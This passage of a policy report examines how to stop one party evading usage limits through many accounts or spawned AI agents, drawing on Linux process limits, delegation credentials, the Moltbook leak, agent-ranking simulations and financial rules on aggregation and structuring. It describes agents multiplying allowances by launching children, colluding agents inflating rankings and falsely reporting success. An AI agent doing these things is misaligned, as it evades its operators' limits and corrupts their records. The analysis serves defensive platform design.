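| 300,000 on the developer | 10 of the 20 requests, if the large customer attempts 404,000 | 202,000 |
| 100 on each account | 20 | 20,000 |
| Both | 20 | 20,000 |
| Both, with the 200 accounts counted as one | 20 | 100 |

With only the developer's cap, the large customer gains nothing from having 200 accounts, because it could send all its requests from one. But nothing protects the small customers from the large one. They want 196,000 requests between them, so total demand is 600,000. If the system refuses requests at random, half get through and each small customer loses ten requests.

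A cap on each account protects the small customers, but the large customer still gets 200 times the intended allowance. Adding the developer's cap changes nothing at this scale, because total use is only 216,000. The developer's cap takes effect only when the large customer has more than 1,040 accounts. If that customer reaches 2,000 accounts, total demand rises to 396,000, and random refusals leave each small customer with about 15 requests.

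The developer can avoid that loss by lowering the cap on each account when demand is high. A temporary cap of 52 requests per account would let every small customer send all 20 of its requests and would limit the large customer, with its 2,000 accounts, to 104,000. Without the developer's cap, the large customer could send 200,000.

Using both caps therefore protects the small customers and limits the model provider's exposure, but only counting the large customer's accounts together holds it to one allowance. The provider could not do this by tightening the developer's cap, because it would have to limit the whole product to 100 requests a day, or one for every 100 accounts.

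The provider may be unable to count the accounts together, because it sees requests from one developer and can't tell the customers apart unless the developer sends a stable code for each. The developer knows its customers better, but it may earn money from all 200 accounts and so have little reason to look for linked ones. A cap on the developer gives it a reason to investigate once capacity runs short, because the false accounts then displace paying customers. If capacity is plentiful, the provider needs another sanction, such as a lower cap for developers who repeatedly miss linked accounts.

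The large customer can also buy from several developers. If ten developers each limit it to 100 requests, it can still make 1,000 in total. If the provider wants to limit that total, the developers have to use codes that let the provider recognise the same customer in different products, which again reduces privacy somewhat.

### Match the unit to the harm

A limit should apply to the smallest unit that contains all the activity causing the harm. A runaway agent can do its damage alone, so its operator can cap each running copy. A heavy customer can take other customers' capacity through any number of keys, so the provider should count the paying organisation's total use. One vote per person requires counting people, even if each has several accounts.

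To limit unauthorised distillation, the provider should count together the outputs collected by all the companies that pool them, often a whole corporate group. Ten subsidiaries that each collect a modest number of outputs do the same harm as one company that collects them all, if they train the same model. Capping the developer whose product they all use would restrict thousands of unrelated customers, and the subsidiaries could still switch products.

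When the platform can't identify the right party, it can cap the closest unit that costs more to obtain than an extra one would yield, and set a looser cap on the next larger unit it can identify. A ticket seller that can't verify people might allow four tickets per payment card and 12 per delivery address. The looser cap should leave room for unrelated people who share the larger unit, and they need a way to show that they are separate. Without one, the fourth flatmate at an address gets no tickets if the other three have each bought four.

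## Count spawned agents against whoever launched them

An agent can launch other agents to split up a job. For example, an agent asked to compare 20 suppliers might start one helper for each. If the platform gives every new agent its own allowance, the parent gains capacity each time it launches a child. Operating system designers faced the same problem with programs that start other programs, and solved it by counting all the descendants' usage against one account.

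### Fork bombs

On Unix-like systems, a process (a running program) can copy itself, which is called forking. A fork bomb is a program that keeps forking. Its copies do the same, so one process becomes two, then four, and after 20 rounds more than a million, unless the machine freezes first.

Limits on each process don't cap the total used by a process and its copies. According to the Linux manual page on resource limits, *getrlimit(2)*, a child process inherits its parent's limits, and an ordinary process can lower its maximum but never raise it. Each copy is therefore at least as restricted as the original, but it gets a separate allowance. If a process limited to 60 seconds of processor time makes 999 copies, the 1,000 processes can use 60,000 seconds in total.

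Linux and the BSD family of Unix systems therefore also limit the number of processes each user can have. Before creating a process, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks how many the user already has and refuses if the user has reached the maximum. This works because an ordinary program can't create a new user for itself. On Linux, a program can escape the limit by obtaining administrator privileges, which exempt its processes.

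Linux can also count by group. An administrator arranges processes in a tree of "control groups". Each process belongs to exactly one group, and a new process starts in its parent's group, as the Linux kernel documentation's *cgroup v2* explains. Each group's count includes all the groups below it, and the strictest limit between a process and the top of the tree applies. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller*, a group limited to two processes contains a subgroup with no limit. A process that moves into the subgroup still can't start more processes than the parent group allows, so creating subgroups doesn't get around the limit.

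Linux limits the number of processes separately from memory because a machine can run out of process IDs while it still has free memory. An agent platform likewise needs to cap the number of live agents as well as their calls, since even idle agents take up storage and may hold votes.

### A budget for the whole family

Suppose a parent agent may make 1,000 calls an hour and launches 20 children, each capped at 100.

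| What the parent launches | Calls per hour with separate allowances | Calls per hour with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 children capped at 100 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 children capped at 50 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 children capped at 100, each launching 20 more with the same cap | 43,000 | 1,000 |

With a shared budget, the children's caps are still useful because they stop one faulty child from using up everything. The caps can add up to more than the budget, as they do here, because some children will need less than their maximum. The platform could instead reserve 50 calls for each child, but calls reserved for an idle child would go to waste. It wastes less if children draw calls in small batches and return what they don't use:

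1. At the start of each hour, the platform cancels all old balances and credits the top-level agent with 1,000 calls.
2. A child that needs calls requests a batch of, say, 25. The platform moves calls from the parent's balance to the child's, up to the size of the batch, the rest of the child's cap or the parent's whole balance, whichever is smallest.
3. Each call reduces the caller's balance by one. An agent with a balance of zero must draw another batch or wait.
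4. A child's own children draw on its balance in the same way. If it runs short, it draws on its parent first, and everything it passes on counts towards its cap.
5. When a child finishes or stops responding, the platform returns its unspent balance to its parent. Any children it leaves running draw on that parent from then on.

During the hour, the calls made and the balances left always add up to 1,000. If the 20 children each draw 25 calls, the parent has 500 left. If eight of them each make ten calls and return the other 15, the parent then has 620. The other 12 children use the 300 calls they drew and could use another 900, but they can draw only the 620. The family then makes 80 + 300 + 620 = 1,000 calls.

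The calls a child agent makes must still count against the account after the child ends. Linux's process limit, by contrast, counts only live processes, so ending one frees a slot. If an hourly budget worked that way, a parent could stop each child when it reached its cap and launch a replacement with a fresh allowance.

The platform has to track usage itself, because the parent agent would gain by understating how much it and its descendants use. It must also check the remaining allowance and deduct from it in a single step. Otherwise, two children that request the last 25 calls at the same moment could both get them.

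### Proving who launched an agent

The kernel can record every process's parent because it creates the processes itself. Operators usually launch agents on their own machines, so a platform can identify who launched an agent only from the credentials the agent presents.

A signed delegation chain can show who launched an agent. The parent signs a credential that identifies the child's key, what the child may do and when its authority ends. The child signs similar credentials for its own children. The platform follows the signatures back to a party it recognises and checks that no agent received more authority than its parent had.

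Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes credentials of this kind from MolTrust, the company he works for. His example is a shopping agent that may place orders with one shop for three months, during set hours and with at most 20 requests an hour. It may not delegate. Where MolTrust's credentials allow delegation, an agent can pass on only authority it already has, and every credential must expire.

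Credentials that can only be narrowed still don't limit the total number of requests. If the shopping agent were allowed to delegate, it could give each of 50 children a credential for 20 requests an hour. No child would have more authority than its parent, but together they could make 1,000 requests an hour. A fork bomb gets past inherited limits in the same way. The platform therefore has to use the chain to find the children's common ancestor and count all their requests against that ancestor's limit.

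Applying one limit to all 50 children requires a running total of their requests. Kroehl emphasises that anyone can verify a signed credential without consulting a central service, but verifying one child's credential doesn't reveal how many requests the other 49 have already made.

If the platform gives a fresh allowance to agents that name no parent, any child can get one by leaving out its chain. The platform can instead refuse such agents or make them pass the same checks as a new customer. It could also put all of them under one small shared budget, but then evaders would crowd out honest agents whose operators haven't adopted the credentials.

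### Where the chain breaks

A child can register as a new customer and start a new family with another 1,000 calls. A family budget therefore works only as well as the checks on top-level identities, such as proof of personhood for an agent's owner. It does reduce the number of checks, because a firm with 5,000 agents has to prove its identity only once.

An agent can also hire agents that belong to other companies. If it has used up its 1,000 calls and hires ten outside agents with 1,000 calls each, it gains the use of 10,000 more. This does little harm if the limit is meant to share out capacity and each contractor has paid for its share. But if the limit is four tickets per customer, the platform should count the contractors' purchases against the customer who hired them. To do that, it needs the chain linking each agent to whoever launched it to continue through the hire, and a contractor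 may not want to disclose a client if it would lose the sale. A marketplace can make disclosure a condition of membership, but a public website may never learn that the agent was hired.

Splitting calls across platforms is harder to prevent. If five platforms accept an agent's credential for 1,000 calls an hour, the agent can make 5,000 calls an hour without exceeding the limit on any of them. This doesn't matter if each platform only wants to protect its own computers, but it defeats a limit on total spending. The issuer can prevent this by issuing five credentials for 200 calls an hour, each valid on one platform, but the agent then can't use calls left over from one platform on another. Alternatively, the platforms can share a counter, but whoever runs it can see where each agent goes.

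An organisation that wants to contain its own agents can divide the budget among them itself. But a party trying to evade a limit would issue itself larger credentials, so limiting it across platforms requires an independent issuer or a shared counter.

### What the Moltbook figures show

Agents on the social network Moltbook post, vote and build up a reputation score called karma. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. Moltbook had no limit on how fast anyone could register agents, and no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

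The number of agents on Moltbook was thus a very poor guide to the number of independent participants. If every agent had one vote, the average owner would have had 88 votes. Moltbook could have counted by owner, because it stored owners' email addresses and their handles on the social network X. A cap of five agents per owner would have limited the 17,000 owners to 85,000 agents. Some owners would probably have opened more owner accounts to get around the cap, which takes little more than another email address.

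The average doesn't show how the agents were distributed. It would be the same if 16,999 owners had one agent each and a single owner had nearly 1.5 million. The 17,000 owner records may also represent fewer than 17,000 people, because one person could have several records.

The figures are also weak evidence about spawning and evasion. A simple script could have registered the agents, so nothing shows that agents launched one another. Moltbook also didn't limit registration, so its users had nothing to evade. Another reason for caution is that outsiders could change the database, which Wiz said raised questions about the integrity of posts, votes and karma scores.

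Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). The ratio supports the claim that people ran fleets, but it doesn't show how closely they directed their agents, since someone with 88 agents may leave them to post on their own.

The leak also exposed a weakness in delegation chains. The database contained every agent's secret key, so an intruder could have acted as any of them. If an intruder signs with a stolen key, a platform that relies on signatures will count the intruder's activity against the victim. Agents can also give keys away. Wiz found private messages in which agents had shared OpenAI API keys in plain text. Anyone who receives such a key can use its owner's whole allowance, and OpenAI will see the activity as the owner's.

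### Registries and trust protocols

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give agents lasting identities or records of their conduct. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up registries for agents' identities, reputations and validation. ERC-8126 lets agents register, undergo verification and receive a risk score from 0 to 100. A platform can attach a budget or a ban to a lasting identifier, but the identifier doesn't stop one owner from registering many agents unless the registry also records and verifies each agent's owner.

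*Toward Web 4.0* found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI or agents had reached final status. This count doesn't measure adoption, because projects already use many standards that are still drafts. The survey compares what the standards specify but does not measure how well they withstand a Sybil attack.

MolTrust's proposal goes further. Kroehl wants outsiders to be able to check whether the owner of a marketplace has followed its own published admission rules. Part of the design is a test of whether enough independent operators rely on those rules. The test requires all of the following:

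- A minimum time has passed since the thresholds were fixed.
- Enough operators have passed a Sybil check.
- Those operators belong to enough independent clusters.
- No single operator has more than a set share of the voting weight.
- No cluster has more than a set share of the total.

Kroehl points out that an attacker could meet a simple headcount requirement by creating identities, but argues that meeting all five conditions at once is much harder. This argument depends on the Sybil check and on the clusters, which the system infers from who endorses whom. If one party can get unconnected honest operators to endorse its identities, those identities may look independent.

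MolTrust's credential system has been running since March 2026, which is evidence that it can issue and check credentials. But MolTrust has published the five-condition test only as a "roadmap level" design, so the running system is not evidence that the test would survive an attack.

### Simulated attacks on voting and ranking

*Deliberative Curation*, the design for shared knowledge bases, outperformed a majority vote in simulation. With 100 agents under moderately adverse conditions, its precision (the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance) was 0.826, compared with 0.791 for the majority vote. Under harsher conditions, the figures were 0.807 and 0.740. Most of the improvement came from making voters seal their votes before anyone revealed theirs. Sealing votes stops separate voters from copying one another, but a party that controls ten voters already knows how all ten will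 vote. The paper leaves a full analysis of attacks to later work, and its simulation never triggered the protocol's sanctions, so the results provide little evidence about Sybil attacks.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, come closer to testing one. They propose AgentRank-UC, which ranks agents by combining how often other agents call them with how well they perform. To keep newcomers visible, the usage score gives every agent some baseline weight, and the rest follows the calls. Let *α* be the fraction that follows the calls and *v* the false agents' share of the baseline. Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that the false agents' share of the usage score lies between

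(1 − *α*)*v* and *α* + (1 − *α*)*v*.

If *α* is 0.85 and all agents have the same baseline, ten false agents among 100 get at least 1.5% of the total score and at most 86.5%. If their owner registers 900 more, the minimum rises to 13.65% and the maximum to 98.65%. The guarantee that makes newcomers visible therefore also rewards owners for registering extra identities. Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest giving verified agents a larger baseline and letting the influence of new ones grow slowly. The larger baseline again depends on identity checks, and a patient attacker can wait until the new agents gain influence.

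Their proof for the combined ranking is even weaker. It assumes that the false agents can't raise their performance scores, and shows only that they can't capture the entire ranking.

In the simulation, five to ten colluding agents inflated their usage by calling one another. The table shows the group's share of the ranking for each of three types of task.

| Ranking method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
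|---|---|---|---|
| Usage only | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| AgentRank-UC | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Performance only | 8% | 9% | 8% |

AgentRank-UC did better than ranking by usage alone, but ranking by performance alone did better still. Most of the other experiments used 100 agents. If this one did too, the group made up 5–10% of the agents and still got more than its proportional share.

The simulation also made defence easier by making the colluding agents slightly slower and riskier than average, which lowered their scores, and by recording their results truthfully. In the proposed system, the calling agent reports whether a call succeeded, so one false agent could falsely report success for another. The agent being called can confirm only the number of calls. The system's defence is to randomly audit about 1–5% of the calling relationships in each reporting period, but the experiment didn't test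 this.

Krishanamachari and Rajesh list Sybil amplification among the problems that still need formal study. A more demanding simulation would let the attacker lie about results and keep adding agents. It could then measure how much rank each extra agent gains, and a platform could compare that gain with the cost of registering an agent.

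## Add up accounts by beneficial owner, as financial regulators do

A platform that counts each agent towards its launcher's limit still has to detect when one party poses as several launchers. Financial regulators have the same problem with traders, who can hold accounts at many brokers and under many company names. American regulators make traders add up their own accounts and can penalise those who don't.

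### The large trader rule

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, used to have no quick way to see how much one party was trading. It could ask brokers for records through the Electronic Blue Sheets system. But according to the SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), those records didn't give the time of a trade and had no common code to identify a trader. Without that code, a firm that used five brokers could look like five customers.

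The SEC therefore adopted Rule 13h-1. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) sets out these steps:

1. A trader adds up its purchases and sales of exchange-listed shares and options in every account for which it makes the investment decisions, including those of companies it controls.
2. If the total reaches two million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month, the trader must promptly register with the SEC. It must renew the registration every year and correct outdated details at the end of each quarter.
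3. The SEC gives the trader an identification number. The trader passes it to each of its brokers and lists the accounts it applies to.
4. For every trade in those accounts, the broker records the number and the time, along with details such as the price, the quantity and the account. The records must be ready the next morning in case the SEC asks for them.

The monthly threshold catches traders who spread their activity over time. A firm that trades $10 million a day stays at half the daily threshold but reaches the monthly one after 20 trading days.

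Purchases and sales both count toward the total. A firm that buys $12 million of shares and sells $12 million on the same day has traded $24 million and must register, even though it ends the day with the same holdings. Options on a company's shares count as the shares they cover, so 500 options covering 100 shares each add 50,000 shares to the total.

Under the rule, one company controls another if it can direct the other's management and policies through ownership, a contract or some other means. The rule presumes control when a company has 25% of the votes. The SEC wanted the parent at the top of each group to register. Some firms objected that parents often know little about their subsidiaries' trading, and that a single number would hide which subsidiary had made a decision. The SEC replied that subsidiaries only need to send their parent a total, and that a group can add suffixes to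 its number to tell its divisions apart.

Rule 13h-1 requires large traders to identify themselves, but it doesn't limit how much anyone trades. It also forbids them to split their accounts to avoid identification. Splitting therefore doesn't remove the obligation, although it can make a breach harder to notice.

### Traders who don't register

Brokers must look out for customers who should have registered as large traders. If a broker knows or has reason to know that a customer is a large trader, and the customer hasn't supplied an identification number, the broker must treat the customer as an "Unidentified Large Trader". The broker must then record the customer's name, address, tax number and account opening date, and report the customer's trades to the SEC on request.

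A broker without actual knowledge is safe from blame if it has reasonable procedures for finding such customers, for example by grouping accounts that share a name or tax number. The procedures must also include telling these customers that they may have to register.

The broker doesn't have to stop them from trading. One commenter had warned the SEC that requiring this would drive customers to less diligent brokers. Some brokers go further than the rule requires. Moomoo, an online broker, gives the account a provisional number, and if the customer doesn't supply a real one within 14 days, it may restrict the account to closing existing positions.

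Each broker has to count only the trades made through it. A trader that does $15 million of business in a day at each of two brokers has to register because its total is $30 million, but neither broker has any reason to know the total. The SEC called the brokers' monitoring a "backstop" and put the main burden on traders. A trader that ignores the duty to register and uses enough brokers may escape notice until someone compares the brokers' records.

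### Position limits and three funds

A futures contract commits two parties to trade something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold in certain markets, partly to stop anyone from holding enough to manipulate the price. These position limits forbid larger holdings outright, so a trader who wants more contracts has a reason to split them across several accounts.

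Under the rules revised by CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), a trader must count these positions together with its own:

- positions whose trading it controls;
- positions in which it has an ownership interest of 10% or more;
- positions of anyone with whom it acts under an express or implied agreement;
- positions it has in several accounts or funds with substantially identical trading strategies.

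According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes*, the requirement concerning identical strategies was new. Under the ownership test alone, an investor could hold 9% of each of ten funds that all made the same trades and count none of their positions. When a position does count, the trader must count all of it, even if they own only a tenth.

A 10% threshold would combine the positions of many largely unrelated businesses, so the CFTC allows exemptions. Passive investors in a fund generally don't have to count its positions. Certain institutions can leave out client accounts run by an independent manager, provided the manager trades without the institution's "day-to-day direction" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). A company that owns 10% or more of another can also count their positions separately if neither knows about the other's trading decisions and they have separate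 traders and trading systems.

An owner who wants separate limits under this last exemption has to file a notice explaining why the positions should be treated separately. A senior officer must certify to the CFTC that the company meets the conditions. CME Group's *Position Limits*, guidance from a large futures exchange, adds that firms must be able to prove this on request.

Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts, and one investor has a stake in three funds that each hold 450.

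| Fund | Investor's stake | Who decides its trades | Contracts that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | The investor | 450 |
| B | 15% | An independent manager | 0 |
| C | 5% | A manager who has agreed to trade in step with fund A | 450 |

The total is 900, so the investor is within the limit. Fund C counts because of the agreement, even though the stake is small. Fund B doesn't count because the investor is passive. If the investor starts telling fund B's manager what to buy, the total rises to 1,350, which is 350 over the limit, even though no shares have changed hands. If B were an ordinary trading company instead of a fund, the 15% stake would count unless the investor claimed the exemption for independent trading.

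The 10% and 25% thresholds are far below the majority stake that triggers Anthropic's ban on foreign-owned customers. A low threshold is easier to justify when crossing it leads only to a report, or when an independent business can claim an exemption.

### The Hunts' soybeans

The CFTC's best-known case of this kind concerned the Texan brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt. In 1977, the brothers, several of their children and a family company together held soybean futures for about 23 million bushels. The limit was three million bushels per trader, so at least eight unrelated traders would have been needed to hold that much lawfully.

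The Hunts argued that they traded separately. In *CFTC v. Hunt* (1979), a federal appeals court upheld the finding that they had acted together, so their positions counted as one position. The court accepted circumstantial evidence of a common plan, so the regulator didn't need a written agreement.

The Hunts settled in 1981 for $500,000 and agreed not to trade soybean futures for two years. A price rise of just over two cents a bushel on 23 million bushels would have earned them enough to cover the fine. The case is good evidence that a regulator can prove concerted trading by people who hold accounts in their own names, but a fine that small would do little to deter others.

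### Making the splitting an offence

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they add up to more than $10,000 in one business day. For example, someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report. The bank adds up deposits and withdrawals separately, so a withdrawal doesn't reduce the total deposited.

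The same deposits on Monday and Tuesday don't trigger a report. But breaking up transactions to avoid a report is a separate federal crime, called structuring. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or structures more than $100,000 in a year. Structuring is a crime even if the money comes from a lawful source and the bank followed the reporting rule.

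To convict someone of structuring, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to evade a reporting requirement, but they no longer have to prove that he knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf went to a Nevada casino with $100,000 in cash to pay towards a gambling debt, and learned that the casino would have to report the payment. He then went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

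Making evasion itself an offence matters most when regulators catch few evaders. Suppose someone gains $1,000 by splitting transactions and has a 5% chance of being caught. If the bank only responds by adding the transactions together, the person may as well try. A penalty of more than $20,000 would make splitting lose money on average, even if detection didn't improve. The offence also means that people can't defend themselves by showing that every transaction was below the threshold. The US statute against ticket bots applies the same idea to purchase limits.

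Evasion can be hard to tell from coincidence. A shop that takes $9,000 a day in cash will make many deposits just below $10,000 without trying to hide anything. American tax investigators used to seize money on suspicion of structuring even when its source was legal. After small businesses complained, Congress in 2019 limited the tax authority's seizures for structuring to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the owner was concealing another crime. Any similar ban on structuring should therefore require evidence of intent as well as a suspicious pattern of amounts.

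### The retreat from ownership registers

Adding up accounts by beneficial owner requires knowing who the owners are. In 2021, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous shell companies. Starting in January 2024, it required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who their beneficial owners were, meaning anyone who exercised substantial control over the company or owned at least 25% of it.

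In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025) reports that the number of companies covered fell from more than 32 million to about 20,000. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and also announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about owners who aren't US persons.

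FinCEN's reasons included privacy and the burden on businesses, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule*. The exemption may also let foreign owners avoid the remaining duty by forming an American company, according to Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026). The rule may change again. National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) expects more lawsuits because the rule greatly narrows an act that is still in force.

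Online platforms could never search this register, because access was restricted mainly to government agencies and financial institutions. But the retreat removes a source that might have helped banks check what their customers told them. Banks must still do their own checks, and a platform that wants to know who owns an American company must likewise ask the company and then find another way to check the answer.

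### The audit trail without names

After the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades across the American stock and options markets. It was meant to hold customers' identities together with their brokers' records, so in principle it could have solved the problem of the trader who uses two brokers.

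The SEC has gradually removed customers' identities from the Consolidated Audit Trail. According to its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), in 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it extended this to the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the United States. In January 2026, it made the changes permanent and let the exchanges delete old customer data and drop the names of foreign customers and companies too.

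The database still uses anonymised customer identifiers, and in March 2026 the SEC (2026) approved a new method of generating them. These identifiers can show that one customer has accounts at two brokers, but not that two companies have the same owner. To find out who a customer is, regulators now rely mainly on the older Electronic Blue Sheets, according to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, an analysis by the law firm Katten. Regulators use these to request names from the brokers, who still hold them.

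On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself instead of leaving it to the exchanges. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same information as now, so the names wouldn't return. The public can comment for 60 days after official publication, and the present arrangement continues until the SEC adopts the proposal.

Critics also complained about the CAT's cost. The SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. After several cost cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

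The CAT has still proved useful. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites an alleged $47 million scheme in which a trader bought and sold ahead of large orders from his associate's employer. SEC staff found the pattern by using the database to match one person's trades with another firm's orders, so the case doesn't show how well the CAT finds a party that splits its trades among many accounts.

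### What an agent platform lacks

Finance has four things that make adding up accounts practical, and platforms that serve software agents have only weak versions of them.

| What finance has | What a platform usually has |
|---|---|
| Licensed intermediaries, such as brokers, that must keep records and can lose their licences | Resellers, cloud companies and agent developers bound only by contract |
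| Legal identities, with names and tax numbers that a broker must collect | An email address, a payment card and perhaps a company name |
| Common records, such as a trader number that every broker uses | Its own account codes, which mean nothing to other platforms |
| Penalties set by law, including fines and prison | Closing accounts, keeping a deposit or suing for breach of contract |

Financial regulators' legal definitions are the easiest part of their approach for a platform to adopt, because they require no licence or government register. A platform's terms can require a customer to count every account it controls, make customers acting under an agreement share one limit, and require anyone who wants separate limits for related firms to show that the firms are independent. The terms can also prohibit splitting activity to avoid a limit.

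Adding up activity across platforms is the hardest part of this approach to apply to agents. The SEC can give a trader one number and require every broker to record it, but no comparable body exists for agents. Platforms could agree on a shared number and use the CAT as a model for limiting the intrusion. The shared records would contain only a code for each operator. The company that checked the operator's identity would keep the name and disclose it only when there was a good reason.

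The weak penalties matter most when a party doesn't mind losing accounts. A platform can partly make up for weak penalties by giving honest firms a reason to register. For example, it might let registered operators hold several accounts openly and apply for a higher combined limit.

### A minimal large-operator report

A platform could adapt the large trader rule by asking its biggest customers for a short report. Suppose an ordinary account may make 1,000 requests a day. An operator would have to file once all its accounts together made more than 10,000 requests in a day or 100,000 in a month, which would spare nearly all small customers the paperwork. The report would contain:

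- the operator's legal name, country and registration number, and a person who can answer questions;
- anyone who owns 25% or more of the operator or controls it in some other way;
- every account the operator controls on the platform, including those it uses through resellers or cloud companies;
- its total activity in the period, with nothing netted off;
- any related firm that it says is independent, with the reasons and a senior officer's signature;
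- whether it acts for clients and, if so, a stable code for each of them.

The platform would then give the operator one number and attach it to all the accounts in the report and every agent they launch. The client codes would let the platform give an accounting firm's 30 clients separate allowances without learning their names, though it would need a way to check that the clients exist. Like large traders, operators would renew the report each year and correct it when it went out of date.

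If an operator passes the threshold without filing, the platform can group the accounts that share a tax number or payment details, give the group a provisional number and tell the operator to register. This follows the SEC's approach to unidentified traders. It catches firms that didn't know about the rule, but a deliberate evader will use different details for each account.

The report makes deliberate evasion easier to punish if the platform discovers it some other way. Without a report, an operator with an extra account can say that the account belongs to another department or that nobody asked about it. Once the operator has signed a list of its accounts, the platform only has to prove that the operator controlled an account missing from the list.

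## Verify who stands behind an identity

A large operator chooses what goes into its reports, so a platform that relies on them needs a way to check them. Attestations can help, but they differ in what they establish. A phone company can confirm that a customer controls a number, but a limit per person requires confirming that the customer doesn't already hold another account under a different name, which far fewer issuers can do.

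### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | How one party passes it repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Someone can read the inbox | Opens more inboxes |
| Phone number | Someone can receive messages at the number | Gets virtual numbers |
| Payment card | A card issuer approves the card | Uses virtual cards |
| Government document with a selfie | A face matches a document | Submits forgeries, or pays other people to take the check |
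| Company registration | A legal entity exists | Registers more companies |
| Hardware key | Someone has a particular device | Buys more devices |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct human enrolled with this issuer | Enrols with other issuers, or rents other people's credentials |

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personhood credentials* that email addresses, phone numbers and hardware keys can't show that two customers are different people, because one person can easily collect several. A hardware key, a small device that a user connects to log in, protects an account from strangers but doesn't show how many other keys its owner has. Card checks are also easy to get around, and they shut out people who can't get a card.

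Government documents are scarcer, because states limit how many each person can have. Инк. reports that Anthropic's check, run by a company called Persona, requires users to take a selfie and photograph the original document, not a scan or electronic copy. But Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence. A passport with a chip is harder to forge, because the chip holds data that the issuing state has signed. Many American identity cards have nothing similar, so websites have to rely on photos or video.

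A document check gives the platform a name, but to enforce a limit the platform must also compare each document with those it has already accepted, so it has to keep some record of them. Someone with two nationalities may still pass twice with two genuine passports.

### One account per person without a name

Proof of personhood can enforce a limit without revealing anyone's name to the platform. Adler and colleagues call their version a *personhood credential*. The issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to track its holder across websites, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records.

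Suppose Ana wants to join a forum that allows one account per person:

1. She enrols with an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials. It can record that someone has enrolled with her ID number without recording which key she added.
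2. At the forum, her phone proves that it holds a secret key matching one of the keys on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the forum doesn't learn which key is hers.
3. Her phone also computes a tag from her secret key and the forum's name, and proves that it did so correctly. The forum stores the tag with her account.

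If *k* is the secret key and *s* is the name of the service, the tag is *F*(*k*, *s*). The function *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, and nobody can work out the key from the result. If Ana tries to open a second account at the forum, her phone has to produce the same tag, so the forum turns her away. A ticket shop has a different *s*, so it gets a different tag and can't match its customer with the forum's member. If the forum bans Ana, it keeps her tag on a blocklist, and she can't return under a new name.

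All this depends on the issuer's check at enrolment. An issuer that relies on existing documents will have the same gaps as those documents. It can instead compare each applicant's iris scan or other body measurement with those of earlier applicants. Or it can ask members to vouch for newcomers, but someone who belongs to several separate social circles may get a credential through each.

Lost phones create a harder problem. Before replacing Ana's credential, the issuer should cancel the old one, but it can't if it kept no record of which key was hers. If it adds a new key anyway, Ana has two credentials, and the new one gives her new tags everywhere, which free her from old bans. Adler and colleagues suggest back-up codes, or credentials that expire so soon that a lost one matters little. Expiry also frees people from bans if each renewal comes with a new key. The issuer can avoid this by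 storing more about its members, which reduces their privacy.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one can decide who takes part online. A service that accepts three issuers must expect up to three accounts per person, which they consider far less of a problem than 100. The service can lower the number by choosing issuers whose members don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. It also has to trust every issuer it accepts, because a dishonest one could add keys for people who don't exist, and the service couldn't tell proofs made with those keys from anyone else's.

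The paper surveys possible designs but doesn't test any of them. It is good evidence of what the cryptography allows, but not of how many people would manage to get a second credential from the same issuer.

### Counting uses without linking them

The tag hides Ana's name from the forum but links everything she does there. A service that only wants to hold her to 100 requests a day doesn't need that link. It can use anonymous rate-limited tokens, which work like a book of tickets:

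1. Each day, Ana's phone creates 100 random serial numbers and disguises them mathematically.
2. The issuer checks her credential, signs the disguised numbers and records that she has had her 100 for the day. It uses a new signing key each day, so nobody can save up old tokens.
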